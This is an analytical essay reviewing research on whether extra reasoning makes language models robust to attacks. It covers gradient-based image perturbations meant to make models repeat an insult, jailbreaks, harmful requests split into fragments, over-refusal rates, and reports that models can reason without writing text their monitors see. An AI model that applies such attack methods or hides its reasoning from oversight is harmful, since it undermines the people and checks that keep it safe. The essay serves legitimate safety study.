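Even a clear rule helps little if an attack stops the model from making sense of its input. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) base their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) on this problem. They propose that extra inference-time compute improves robustness more when the components of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data.

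On this view, a model may understand an unfamiliar input if it has seen the parts before, much as a reader can understand a new sentence made of known words. Developers can make the parts of an attack familiar through *adversarial training*, or training a model on attacked examples. The model can then follow an instruction to resist the attack, and extra compute can help it do so. If this is right, models that are already robust should gain the most from extra compute.

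McDonald and colleagues tested this on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that takes both images and text. The original had no adversarial training. The second, FARE, had light adversarial training of its vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. The third, Delta2, had extensive adversarial training of the whole system. Under attack, the three averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 on four image benchmarks.

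The attacker in the first experiment had access to the model's internals. It calculated which small changes to the image would make a chosen reply more likely, applied them, and repeated this up to 300 times. It could change each pixel's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 16. The image also contained a written insult and a refusal to answer, which the attack was meant to make the model repeat. In half the runs, the researchers added a security instruction telling the model not to let text in the image influence its answer.

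They measured the attacker's loss, which falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely. A higher loss therefore means a more robust model.

| Model | Prior robustness | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| LLaVA | Low | 2.0 | Attack succeeded | Negative |
| FARE | Medium | 7.0 | 7.2 | Neutral |
| Delta2 | High | 12.4 | 21.1 | Positive |

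The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the experiment was small and artificial. Each figure is an average of two runs, and LLaVA's results varied widely. The researchers also began each reply for the model with a correct description of the picture, so it could comply by stopping there. Without this opening, the instruction made little difference to any of the models. When they replaced the description with random tokens, Delta2's benefit from the instruction shrank from about 9 points to 1. The experiment shows that a model may need to be fairly robust before a clear instruction helps, but it didn't vary the amount of reasoning.

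A second experiment added compute by lengthening the prompt. The attacker altered pictures to make the models misreport an object's shape, colour or texture. The researchers told the models to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture, and added a true description such as "A round soccer ball sits in the grass" between one and five times. They counted how many steps the attacker needed.

When colour values could change by up to 64, five copies of the description raised the number of steps from 25 to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE and from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA. A smaller limit of 16 kept the pictures closer to FARE's training data, and FARE's number of steps rose from 18.8 to 27.2. McDonald and colleagues take this as evidence that extra compute can help less robust models too if the attack is mild enough. But FARE's proportional gain was similar at both limits, 45%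 at the smaller and 37% at the larger. A rerun with slightly different wording fits the hypothesis better, with gains of 76% at the smaller limit and 11% at the larger.

The extra text also contained the right answer, so it did more than add computation. About two thirds of Delta2's gain came from adding the instruction and one copy of the description, and the rest came from the other four copies. Both experiments are better evidence about clear instructions and readable inputs than about longer reasoning.

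### Images with definite labels

If reasoning helps where answers are checkable, it should help with image classification, because each picture has a definite label. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures with pixel changes designed to fool Google's Bard. An attack succeeds if the model chooses a wrong label.

They reported the results as accuracy and described a consistent improvement with more compute. McDonald and colleagues read the same results less favourably. Attack success fell only from about 46% to 39%, or by 14 pictures, and then levelled off, whereas the success rates of many of the text attacks had fallen close to zero. Some of the remaining errors were presumably ordinary mistakes, but o1-v made far fewer on the unaltered pictures. Nobody had designed these attacks specifically for o1-v, so a determined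 attacker could probably do better.

McDonald and colleagues then gave the three LLaVA models the same pictures, with 30 possible labels for each. They asked the models to choose a label either straight away or after writing a description of the picture, a simple form of reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures, without and with reasoning | Accuracy on attacked pictures, without and with reasoning |
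|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

Reasoning removed 41% of LLaVA's errors on unaltered pictures but only 10% on attacked ones. For Delta2, it removed 28% on unaltered pictures and 29% on attacked ones. The labels were the same in both sets, so having a definite right answer was not enough for LLaVA to get the full benefit of reasoning. The comparison between models is less certain, because their gains on attacked pictures differ by at most nine pictures. Using a large model did not solve the problem either. On a harder version of the test, reasoning raised a 90-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on attacked pictures from 27.0% to 27.5%.

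Another test used separate models for vision and reasoning. The LLaVA models described the attacked pictures in words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose labels from the descriptions alone, with either a low or a high reasoning budget. One picture showed an American coot, a dark water bird. The original LLaVA described it as a colourful abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" with both budgets. Delta2 described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird with the low budget but the right one with the high budget. Across the whole set, more reasoning did not help Claude when it worked from the original LLaVA's descriptions.

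The most direct test used budget forcing to control how long a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, reasoned. The original model gained little robustness on Attack-Bard from thousands of tokens of reasoning. After the researchers trained only its vision encoder to resist attacks, longer reasoning produced significant gains. The language model that did the reasoning had not changed, so this is good evidence that poor perception had limited the original model's gains.

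But the most robust versions did not always gain the most from extra reasoning. Models whose encoders were trained against weaker attacks were more accurate on attacked pictures after a single token of reasoning, but improved less with more. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the gains that reasoning could offer. Adversarial training can also make a model worse on ordinary inputs. The version of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, recommends combining adversarial training with extra inference-time compute.

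People who think self-verification matters can accept nearly all of this. A definite label doesn't help a model that can't see the picture well enough to check its answer. If an attack makes a coot look like a swimmer, the model will accept "seashore" at least as readily as the right label, even after rechecking.

Work on ordinary images supports this reply. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) attributes some failures to poor perception and concludes that processing the image again is unlikely to recover the missing evidence. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, compared versions of Qwen3-VL-32B with and without reasoning and found that they had broadly similar accuracy on most types of image.

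One example from the InternVL test, a picture of a weevil (a beetle with a long snout), looks like a case of checking. The model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times with the robust encoder. With the original encoder, it mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and gave a wrong answer. The robust encoder may have restored the model's ability to check, or it may simply have let the model recognize the weevil from the start. Nobody measured how often either version would accept right and wrong labels, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

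The reply does require a change to the self-verification view. The revised view is that reasoning helps when the model can carry out the test of correctness on the particular input, not whenever the task has an agreed test. Whether the model can do this depends partly on how familiar the input is.

### Where the two views disagree

Once the self-verification view makes this change, the image results no longer distinguish it from its rival. Other cases still could.

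| Case | Prediction if self-verification matters | Prediction if clear rules and familiar inputs matter |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule and familiar input, but the model cannot check its answer | No gain from more reasoning | Gain |
| Checkable answer and familiar input, but no clear rule about the attacker's text | Gain | Little or no gain |
| Definite answer, but the model cannot interpret the input | No gain | No gain |

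The statute example, in which extra reasoning helped models ignore an unrelated request, comes close to the first case. But the models could have checked whether they had answered that request, so the result counts only against the narrower view that extra reasoning requires models to be able to check whether their answers are true.

A better test would use a rule that a model can follow but can't easily check afterwards. Suppose a model has to mark an essay and ignore a margin note praising the essay. No single mark is correct, and a mark of 7 doesn't show whether the note had an effect. Researchers could still measure the note's influence by comparing average marks with and without it. If more reasoning reduced that influence, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to self-verification.

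To test a checkable answer without a clear rule, a user could offer a false argument about a sum, with nothing in the prompt about whom to trust. But training may have already supplied a rule. In their image tests, McDonald and colleagues assume that models have an implicit rule to classify pictures without being swayed by small changes. If implicit rules count, almost every task has one, and the rival view could explain a gain on any input that the model can read.

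Longer reasoning usually helped against the attacks through optimised vectors, although these inputs were far from anything in the models' training. In one example from Zaremba and colleagues, the model's reasoning interpreted the attacker's vector in several ways, including as "ournemouth" and "arrollo", but the model still multiplied 86 by 72 correctly. The multiplication problem and the instruction to ignore the attacker's text were in ordinary words, whereas the attacks on images altered what the model had to identify. These results fit the RICH if only the parts of the prompt that the model needs for its task have to be familiar.

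## The case that reasoning rarely changes a safety decision

Both views assume that a model's reasoning affects what it does. That may often be false when the model is deciding whether to refuse a request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that they could usually predict, before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, whether it would refuse. If the decision is already fixed at that point, longer reasoning can't make models much more robust, however clear the rules are and however well the models can check their work.

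The researchers tested four open models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model received 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts, many of which sound harmful. Four classifiers judged whether each final response was a refusal. When the researchers needed a single label, they required at least three votes out of four.

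They chose difficult harmful prompts because models refuse nearly every prompt in some older benchmarks. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful prompts and GPT-OSS-20B with 27%. But GPT-OSS-20B also refused 45% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6% for Qwen3-8B.

### Predicting a refusal from the first token

For each token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, which it uses to predict the next token. Ri and colleagues trained a *linear probe* on the list for the first token of the reasoning. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for how likely the model is to refuse. The researchers fitted the weights on some prompts and tested them on others.

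They evaluated the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that the model refused than to one it answered. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect probe would give 1. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. A similar probe that saw only the first word of the reasoning did little better than guessing, so the models weren't just starting their refusals with a distinctive word. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

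A predictable decision can still be a good one. Ri and colleagues point out that some prompts are so clear that a model can respond correctly without deliberating. They also cite research on ordinary reasoning problems, where a model's final answer can often be predicted from its early representations if the question is easy, but much less reliably if it is hard. Easy prompts can't fully explain the predictability here, though, because Qwen3-8B complied with most of the harmful prompts, so most of the outcomes the probe had to predict on that set were mistakes.

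The probe also shows only a correlation between the early representation and the decision. A prompt may make a refusal likely while the model still needs its reasoning to reach that decision. A classifier given only the prompt might have predicted refusals just as well. The comparison probe doesn't rule this out, because its input was one word of the reasoning and none of the request. To show that the early representation causes the decision, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the decision changes.

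### Cutting the reasoning short

In a second experiment, Ri and colleagues generated eight reasoning texts for each prompt and kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of each one. They generated eight final responses from each resulting text. If a share $q$ of those responses were refusals, the text scored $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 when all or none of the responses are refusals and 1 when half are.

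Flipping a coin for each response would give an average of 0.875. All four models averaged below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning, and the scores fell further at later cuts. We would expect an average of 0.2 if every cut-off text led to the same decision about 94% of the time.

This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the score only compares responses that follow the same text. A model could comply eight times out of eight when made to answer early, refuse eight times out of eight after finishing its reasoning, and still score zero at both points. Ruling this out requires comparing refusal rates between the cuts, which Ri and colleagues also did. They found that three of the models tended to comply more as they reasoned longer, with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point changed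 little, which fits the flat refusal rates that Wu and colleagues found with budget forcing.

Reasoning about a request can still look like real deliberation. The researchers had three other models label each sentence of the reasoning for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched from leaning one way to leaning the other at least once. To test whether a switch affected the final response, the researchers generated 100 responses from the text just before it and 100 from the text just after it.

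About 74% of the changes came when the outcome was already fixed, meaning that at least 95% of the responses from the earlier point went the same way. Depending on the model, 71–92% of all changes had no statistically significant effect. Some of them couldn't have had much effect, because a sentence that leans towards refusal can't add much if 98% of responses are already refusals. A sentence leaning the other way could have had a large effect, but usually didn't.

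The changes that did have an effect nearly always moved the decision in the direction of the text, but there was only one for every five to eleven reasoning texts on average. So these models can deliberate about safety in writing, though they seldom did on these prompts.

### Turning the reasoning off

If reasoning improves safety decisions, a model should make worse ones without it. Ri and colleagues generated 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority decisions. The decision stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. At the low end, reasoning changed the decision on 30% of prompts, so changes were not always rare.

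More importantly, the changes didn't clearly make the models safer. No model improved on both attack success and over-refusal. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with reasoning on, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception when the researchers also counted smaller shifts that didn't change the majority. This is roughly what would happen if reasoning made a model more or less cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

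However, requiring improvement on both measures is strict. A model that refused 20 more of every 100 harmful requests, but also one more of every 100 harmless ones, would fail despite distinguishing between them much better. A fairer test is the difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests.

One of the safety methods that Ri and colleagues tested, SafeRemind, comes close to forcing a model to check itself. It interrupts the reasoning up to three times with the words "Wait, let me think again. Does this request involve potentially harmful content?" It didn't improve any of the four models on both measures, but its effects on refusal rates varied.

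| Model | Harmful prompts refused, without and with reminders | Harmless prompts refused, without and with reminders | Difference between the two rates, without and with reminders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% → 19.2% | 6.0% → 11.0% | 7.1 → 8.2 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% → 67.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% | 8.2 → 22.6 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% → 66.7% | 38.5% → 70.4% | 14.2 → −3.7 points |
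| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% → 78.7% | 44.9% → 49.2% | 28.6 → 29.5 points |

The reminders made Olmo-3-7B-Think much better at separating harmful from harmless prompts, but it also raised many more false alarms. Phi-4-Reasoning lost what ability it had, and the other two models barely changed. Telling a model to check a request can therefore make it a better judge, but not reliably.

### Harm that a model has to piece together

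The strongest evidence that more reasoning can improve refusals comes from requests whose purpose isn't stated. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into two, three or four fragments, none of which contained the whole request. The researchers gave models the fragments alone or scattered them through books to make prompts of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. The user then asked, "Based on the inserted facts, describe the complete procedure." As a control, the researchers also inserted each request whole.

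Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses to the whole requests was 100% without surrounding text and 95% at 64,000 tokens. For the split requests, it was 56% and 42%. The models could usually put the fragments together. When the researchers split harmless requests the same way, GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed at least 95% of them correctly at every length, yet at 64,000 tokens it responded safely to only 48% of the split harmful requests.

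Fu and colleagues report that the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high "across context lengths", but they don't say which model these averages describe. Their more specific results come from two models.

| Model and length of prompt | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B, fragments alone | 72% | 91% | 92% |
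| GPT-OSS-120B, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

The overall averages can't be simple averages for GPT-OSS-120B, because its average at low effort would have been 28% even if it had given no safe responses at 16,000 tokens. They may describe GPT-OSS-20B. In any case, they don't show how the other 13 models respond to a change in effort.

The study's definition of "safe" was also loose. An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for completely fulfilling the harmful request, counted as unsafe. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort explained a software attack step by step, with some advice about responsible use. The judge scored the response 4, so it counted as safe. Some of the improvement may therefore come from incomplete or softened answers rather than refusals.

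### Working out the harm or judging it

The two studies would be compatible if reasoning helps a model work out that a request is harmful but does little once the model only has to make a judgement. Ri and colleagues mostly gave their models a complete request to judge, whereas Fu and colleagues made theirs assemble the request first.

Some of Fu and colleagues' results support this. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-OSS-120B's share of safe responses by 51 points at 64,000 tokens, but by only 20 points when the model received the fragments alone. Gains were also larger when the request was split in harder ways. When the researchers classified GPT-OSS-20B's failures, the share of responses in which it didn't recognise the harm fell from 72.7% at low effort to 13.0% at high effort, while the share in which it gave a warning but complied anyway fell only from 20.3% to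 10.0%.

The comparison between prompt lengths is weaker than it looks, because the model had much more room to improve on the long prompts. High reasoning effort eliminated 71% of GPT-OSS-120B's unsafe responses to the fragments alone and 58% of those at 64,000 tokens, so by this measure reasoning helped more when the model had less to piece together.

In another test, a different system prompt told models to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. This raised the share of safe responses from 68% to 97% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. Over-refusal rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-OSS-20B but fell slightly for GPT-4.1. Since one instruction had such a large effect, many of the original failures probably happened because the models never assessed whether the procedure was harmful, even though they were able to. Extra reasoning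 may help mainly by giving a model more chances to make that assessment.

The software attack shows how this can happen. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning began with the steps of the attack. At medium effort, the model considered OpenAI's policy and decided that a description was allowed. At high effort, it first leaned the same way, then went back over the policy and refused. Its reasoning identified the attack correctly at all three levels, so the extra reasoning changed only the judgement about whether to allow the description. This is only one example, but it is the opposite of what the reconciliation predicts.

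Ri and colleagues' results don't fit it neatly either. Jailbreaks often disguise a request as fiction or role-play, so a model has something to work out there too. Yet three of their four models complied more often when they reasoned.

A simpler explanation is that the models differ. All of Fu and colleagues' results on effort come from the GPT-OSS family, and GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in Ri and colleagues' study that refused more with reasoning on. Its training may have taught it to consult a policy while reasoning, as it did in the software example. But in Ri and colleagues' tests it also refused more harmless requests. Fu and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal at each level of effort, so some of the gains they found could come from greater caution. Repeating their test on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, with both harmful and harmless fragments, would show how much the results depend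 on the model rather than the task.

The prompts also differ in how clear the right decision is. Fu and colleagues' models refused almost every request they saw whole, so they could judge these requests reliably once they considered them. Ri and colleagues chose harmful prompts that often get past models and harmless ones that often trigger refusals. Even GPT-OSS-20B, the best of the four models at telling them apart, refused the harmful prompts only 29 points more often than the harmless ones. The self-verification view predicts that more reasoning would help in the first study but not the second, because only the first used requests the models could judge well. The results therefore give the view some support, although neither study was designed to test it.

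### Reasoning that leaves no text

All of these experiments vary or examine the reasoning a model writes down, but models can also reason without writing. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, including their need to write out their working on hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out its working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

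Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without visible text. An OpenAI team including Pachocki (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves as the underlying base models get better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve it.

A model computes while it reads the prompt, so turning off the visible reasoning doesn't turn off all reasoning. Ri and colleagues' probe picked up the signal of a coming refusal near the end of that reading stage. The signal could reflect a quick reaction to the wording, or a judgement the model had already reached without writing anything. Their models were much smaller than GPT-6 Astra, but deciding whether to refuse a request may take far less work than a 40-minute mathematics problem. Their evidence therefore bears on whether *written* reasoning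 changes a safety decision, not on how much computation went into the decision beforehand.

The length of the text can also overstate how much reasoning affects a decision, since most of the switches between sides that Ri and colleagues examined added words without changing the outcome. Token counts are especially misleading when comparing generations of models, because a recent model that writes nothing may reason more than an older one that writes a page. If a newer model's robustness doesn't change with reasoning length, it could be because the model did the useful reasoning before writing its first visible token. Researchers could test for this by turning visible reasoning off and asking the model directly whether a request is harmful. If it already answers correctly, longer written reasoning can do little to improve its judgement, though it may still help the model act on that judgement.

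## Mathematics and code: how well models check their own work

If reasoning models resist attacks by checking their answers, the effect should be clearest in mathematics and code, where a calculation or a test run can often settle whether an answer is right. Researchers have studied self-checking in both areas, but almost always by measuring accuracy on ordinary questions. Those results can show whether models are able to check their own work, as the self-verification view assumes, but not whether they still can when the input contains an attacker's text.

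### Why checking can be easier than finding

In a small sudoku with four rows and four columns, the solver has to fill the empty squares so that every row, column and two-by-two block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Checking a finished grid means looking at 12 groups of four squares. If ten squares are empty, there are about a million ways to fill them, although a good solver rules out most of these quickly.

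The difference matters more as the grid grows. Checking a grid takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size. Every known method for solving the hardest grids takes far longer. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. If the two classes turned out to be the same, finding a solution would never be drastically harder than checking one.

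Most computer scientists think the classes P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Davidson and colleagues call finding a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, which overstates what we know about sudoku and similar puzzles. A journal published a claimed proof, but Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the proof rested on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

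In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, $n$. 3-SAT is the problem of setting the variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. The previous record was about $1.307^n$ steps, according to the web page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. The new algorithm's time scales roughly like $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *Podcast about the Topic*.

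That is slower than exponential growth but faster than any polynomial, so checking an answer may still be much easier than finding one. The new algorithm makes little difference to puzzles of ordinary size. If we take both formulas literally and use natural logarithms, it beats the old record only above about a million variables.

In some mathematics, checking an answer is not much easier than finding it. Lu and colleagues contrast sudoku with matrix multiplication, where they see no shortcut for checking the result. Ordinary multiplication is similar. The last digit may expose a wrong answer, but confirming that 66 times 53 is 3,498 mostly means multiplying again. Yet Zaremba and colleagues found some of their clearest gains in robustness in arithmetic. If checking caused those gains, it did so even though it was not much easier than solving.

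### What models gain from checking themselves

Complexity theory describes the best possible algorithms, and a language model may be far from these. Much of the later work builds on measurements by Song and colleagues. They used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each one once. In one method it only labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and in another it gave reasons and a score from 1 to 10.

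On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the harder MATH benchmark, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models, even though they could solve some of the problems. When models checked answers by giving reasons and a score, the share of the possible improvement that checking delivered (the relative gap) rose steadily with the computation used to train them. The absolute gap, which is the improvement itself, showed no such trend.

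The absolute gains on GSM8K were small. Qwen-2 72B, which has 72 billion parameters, improved its accuracy by 2.3 points when it scored its own answers. When it scored the smaller Qwen-2 7B's answers, the 7B model's accuracy rose by 5.3 points, compared with 2.0 points when the 7B model scored its own. When the 0.5B model scored the 72B model's answers, accuracy fell by 3.1 points because it gave higher scores to wrong answers.

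Sudoku should have been easier to check. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 four-by-four puzzles, each with a single solution.

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before checking | Gain from checking |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On sudoku, checking nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, to about 26%. If all the puzzles had been equally hard, this would mean that the model accepted correct grids about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones. The only other models that gained much were of similar size. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but not sudoku. So a model can be unable to check answers that a computer program can check easily, even if it can check mathematics that looks harder.

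Song and colleagues also tested whether models could keep improving by repeating the process. They trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers that had passed the models' own checks, then had the retrained models answer and check again. The gain from checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. Single answers became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many answers was right fell. The models may have rejected correct answers that they rarely produced, so that each round of filtering removed more of them.

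Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, propose a simple model of this slowdown. Let $G$ be the difference between the quality of the answers a model selects by checking and the quality of its ordinary answers. They assume that both kinds of answer improve in proportion to $kG-b$, where $k$ and $b$ are constants, but that ordinary answers improve faster, at rate $\alpha$ rather than $\beta$. The difference then shrinks exponentially towards a fixed level:

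$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(\alpha-\beta)(kG-b), \qquad G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \left(G(0)-\frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

The equations fit the paper's experiments well. However, the paper mainly measures quality by how much probability a model gives its own answers, so a model that becomes more confident counts as better even if it is wrong. The paper also reports that outside data can raise the level at which improvement stops, if the data improve the checking.

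These results come from training, and a model that reasons for longer about one question isn't being retrained. But rereading its work also gives it no new information, so we might expect repeated checks of the same kind to stop finding new errors. Different kinds of check may do better. For Qwen-1.5 7B, the verdicts from three checking methods correlated at only 0.18 to 0.39, and keeping only the answers that passed several useful checks improved the results.

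### Asking newer models to look again

The trend that Song and colleagues found in base models did not carry over to reasoning models. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after they were trained to reason. The training made them better at solving problems, but they gained less from judging their own finished answers. They also became more useful for judging answers from other families of models. Models accepted more of each other's wrong answers when their solutions were more similar.

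Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They showed models their own answers and asked them to revise those answers, without saying whether the originals were right. One task was SAT, a more general form of 3-SAT, in which a model can check its answer by going through the conditions one at a time. Another was a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. The table gives the share of all questions on which a model corrected a wrong answer or changed a right answer to a wrong one.

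| Model | SAT: corrected | SAT: spoiled | Exam: corrected | Exam: spoiled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On SAT, the second look removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected roughly three quarters of its wrong answers and changed none of its right ones to wrong ones. It is very unlikely to have done this just by trying again, so it must have been able to tell many right answers from wrong ones.

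Accuracy also rose on the exam, but Haiku abandoned more than three quarters of the answers it had first got right. Only 11% of its first answers were right, and many of those were probably lucky guesses. Its score still rose because it had so many wrong answers to correct. A second look can therefore improve accuracy while leaving right answers very unstable, which is a bad sign for robustness.

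Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to check answers to various reasoning tasks. Self-correction helped more on tasks with higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This supports the self-verification view for accuracy. But tasks that needed more reasoning also gained more, with a correlation of 0.54, and the ratings are only models' estimates.

Results on school mathematics are less consistent. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open models and found that asking a model to revise its answers lowered accuracy on GSM8K in 10 of 28 cases. The effect depends on the initial accuracy $A$, the share $R$ of wrong answers that the model corrects, and the share $H$ of right answers that it makes wrong.

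$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-A)R - AH$$

A model that starts at 90% accuracy has many more right answers to lose than errors to correct. If it spoils 4% of its right answers, it has to correct 36% of its wrong ones to keep its accuracy the same. One version of Phi-4, a reasoning model from Microsoft, started at 92%, corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31. That is close to no effect, and the experiment often cut the model's reasoning short. An attacker who argues for a wrong answer is trying to raise $H$, so a more accurate model has more right answers to lose if the attacker succeeds.

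Llama-3.1-8B improved the most on GSM8K, from 17% to 43% accuracy, but it also changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. I would not read much into the improvement, because 17% is suspiciously low for this model on grade-school math, and the second attempt may have fixed something other than faulty reasoning.

Training can make a model a much better judge of its own work. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that one of its models tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). To address this, the researchers had mathematicians score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a verifier to predict the scores. A verifier could predict the right score while inventing the faults, so they trained another model to check that the faults it reported were real.

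They then trained the model that writes proofs to assess its own work as well. About three quarters of its reward depended on the quality of the proof and the rest on the accuracy of its self-assessment, so it got more reward for admitting a mistake than for claiming a flawed proof was correct. For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the criticisms to write better versions, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians confirmed its score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

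This is strong evidence that self-checking can work on problems with no simple numerical answer. It also shows that a model's ability to check depends on its training as well as on the task. But better checking is hard to separate from better solving. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to check their own mathematics became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better. If such a model were also more robust, the reason could be either better checking or better solving.

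### Voting without a verifier

A majority vote can raise accuracy even though the model never judges an answer. Suppose that each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that only one wrong answer is possible. Three votes produce the right result with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

This turns 60% accuracy into 64.8%, and 40% into 35.2%. More votes increase the effect, so with 101 votes, 60% becomes about 98% and 40% becomes about 2%.

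When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model is right 40% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice, voting over three answers, with ties broken at random, raises its accuracy to 49.6%.

Iyengar used public data with 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. A single answer was right 27% of the time, and majority voting was right about 43% of the time. At least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, so a perfect verifier could have more than doubled the score from voting. Voting could not help with problems on which the model usually made the same mistake.

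Voting could also make a model more robust. If an attack cuts the share of right answers from 90% to 60%, and every wrong answer is the one the attacker wants, the attack succeeds 40% of the time against a single answer but only about 2% against a majority vote of 101 answers. But if a stronger attack cuts the share of right answers to 40%, voting raises the attack's success rate from 60% to about 98%.

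This is a serious problem for the word "only" in the claim. A model can do much the same thing as voting within one chain of reasoning, by working out a sum three times and keeping the result that comes up twice. This weakens the objection that voting isn't extra reasoning because no single chain gets longer. Counting agreement between answers as a kind of check could save the claim. Song and colleagues' formula would allow this, since the score it gives an answer could be how often the model produces it. But the claim would then mean little more than that reasoning helps when it helps a model pick better answers.

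If self-verification means judging whether an answer is correct, models don't need it for extra reasoning to improve their accuracy. They probably don't need it for extra reasoning to improve their robustness either, at least against attacks that leave the right answer as their most common one.

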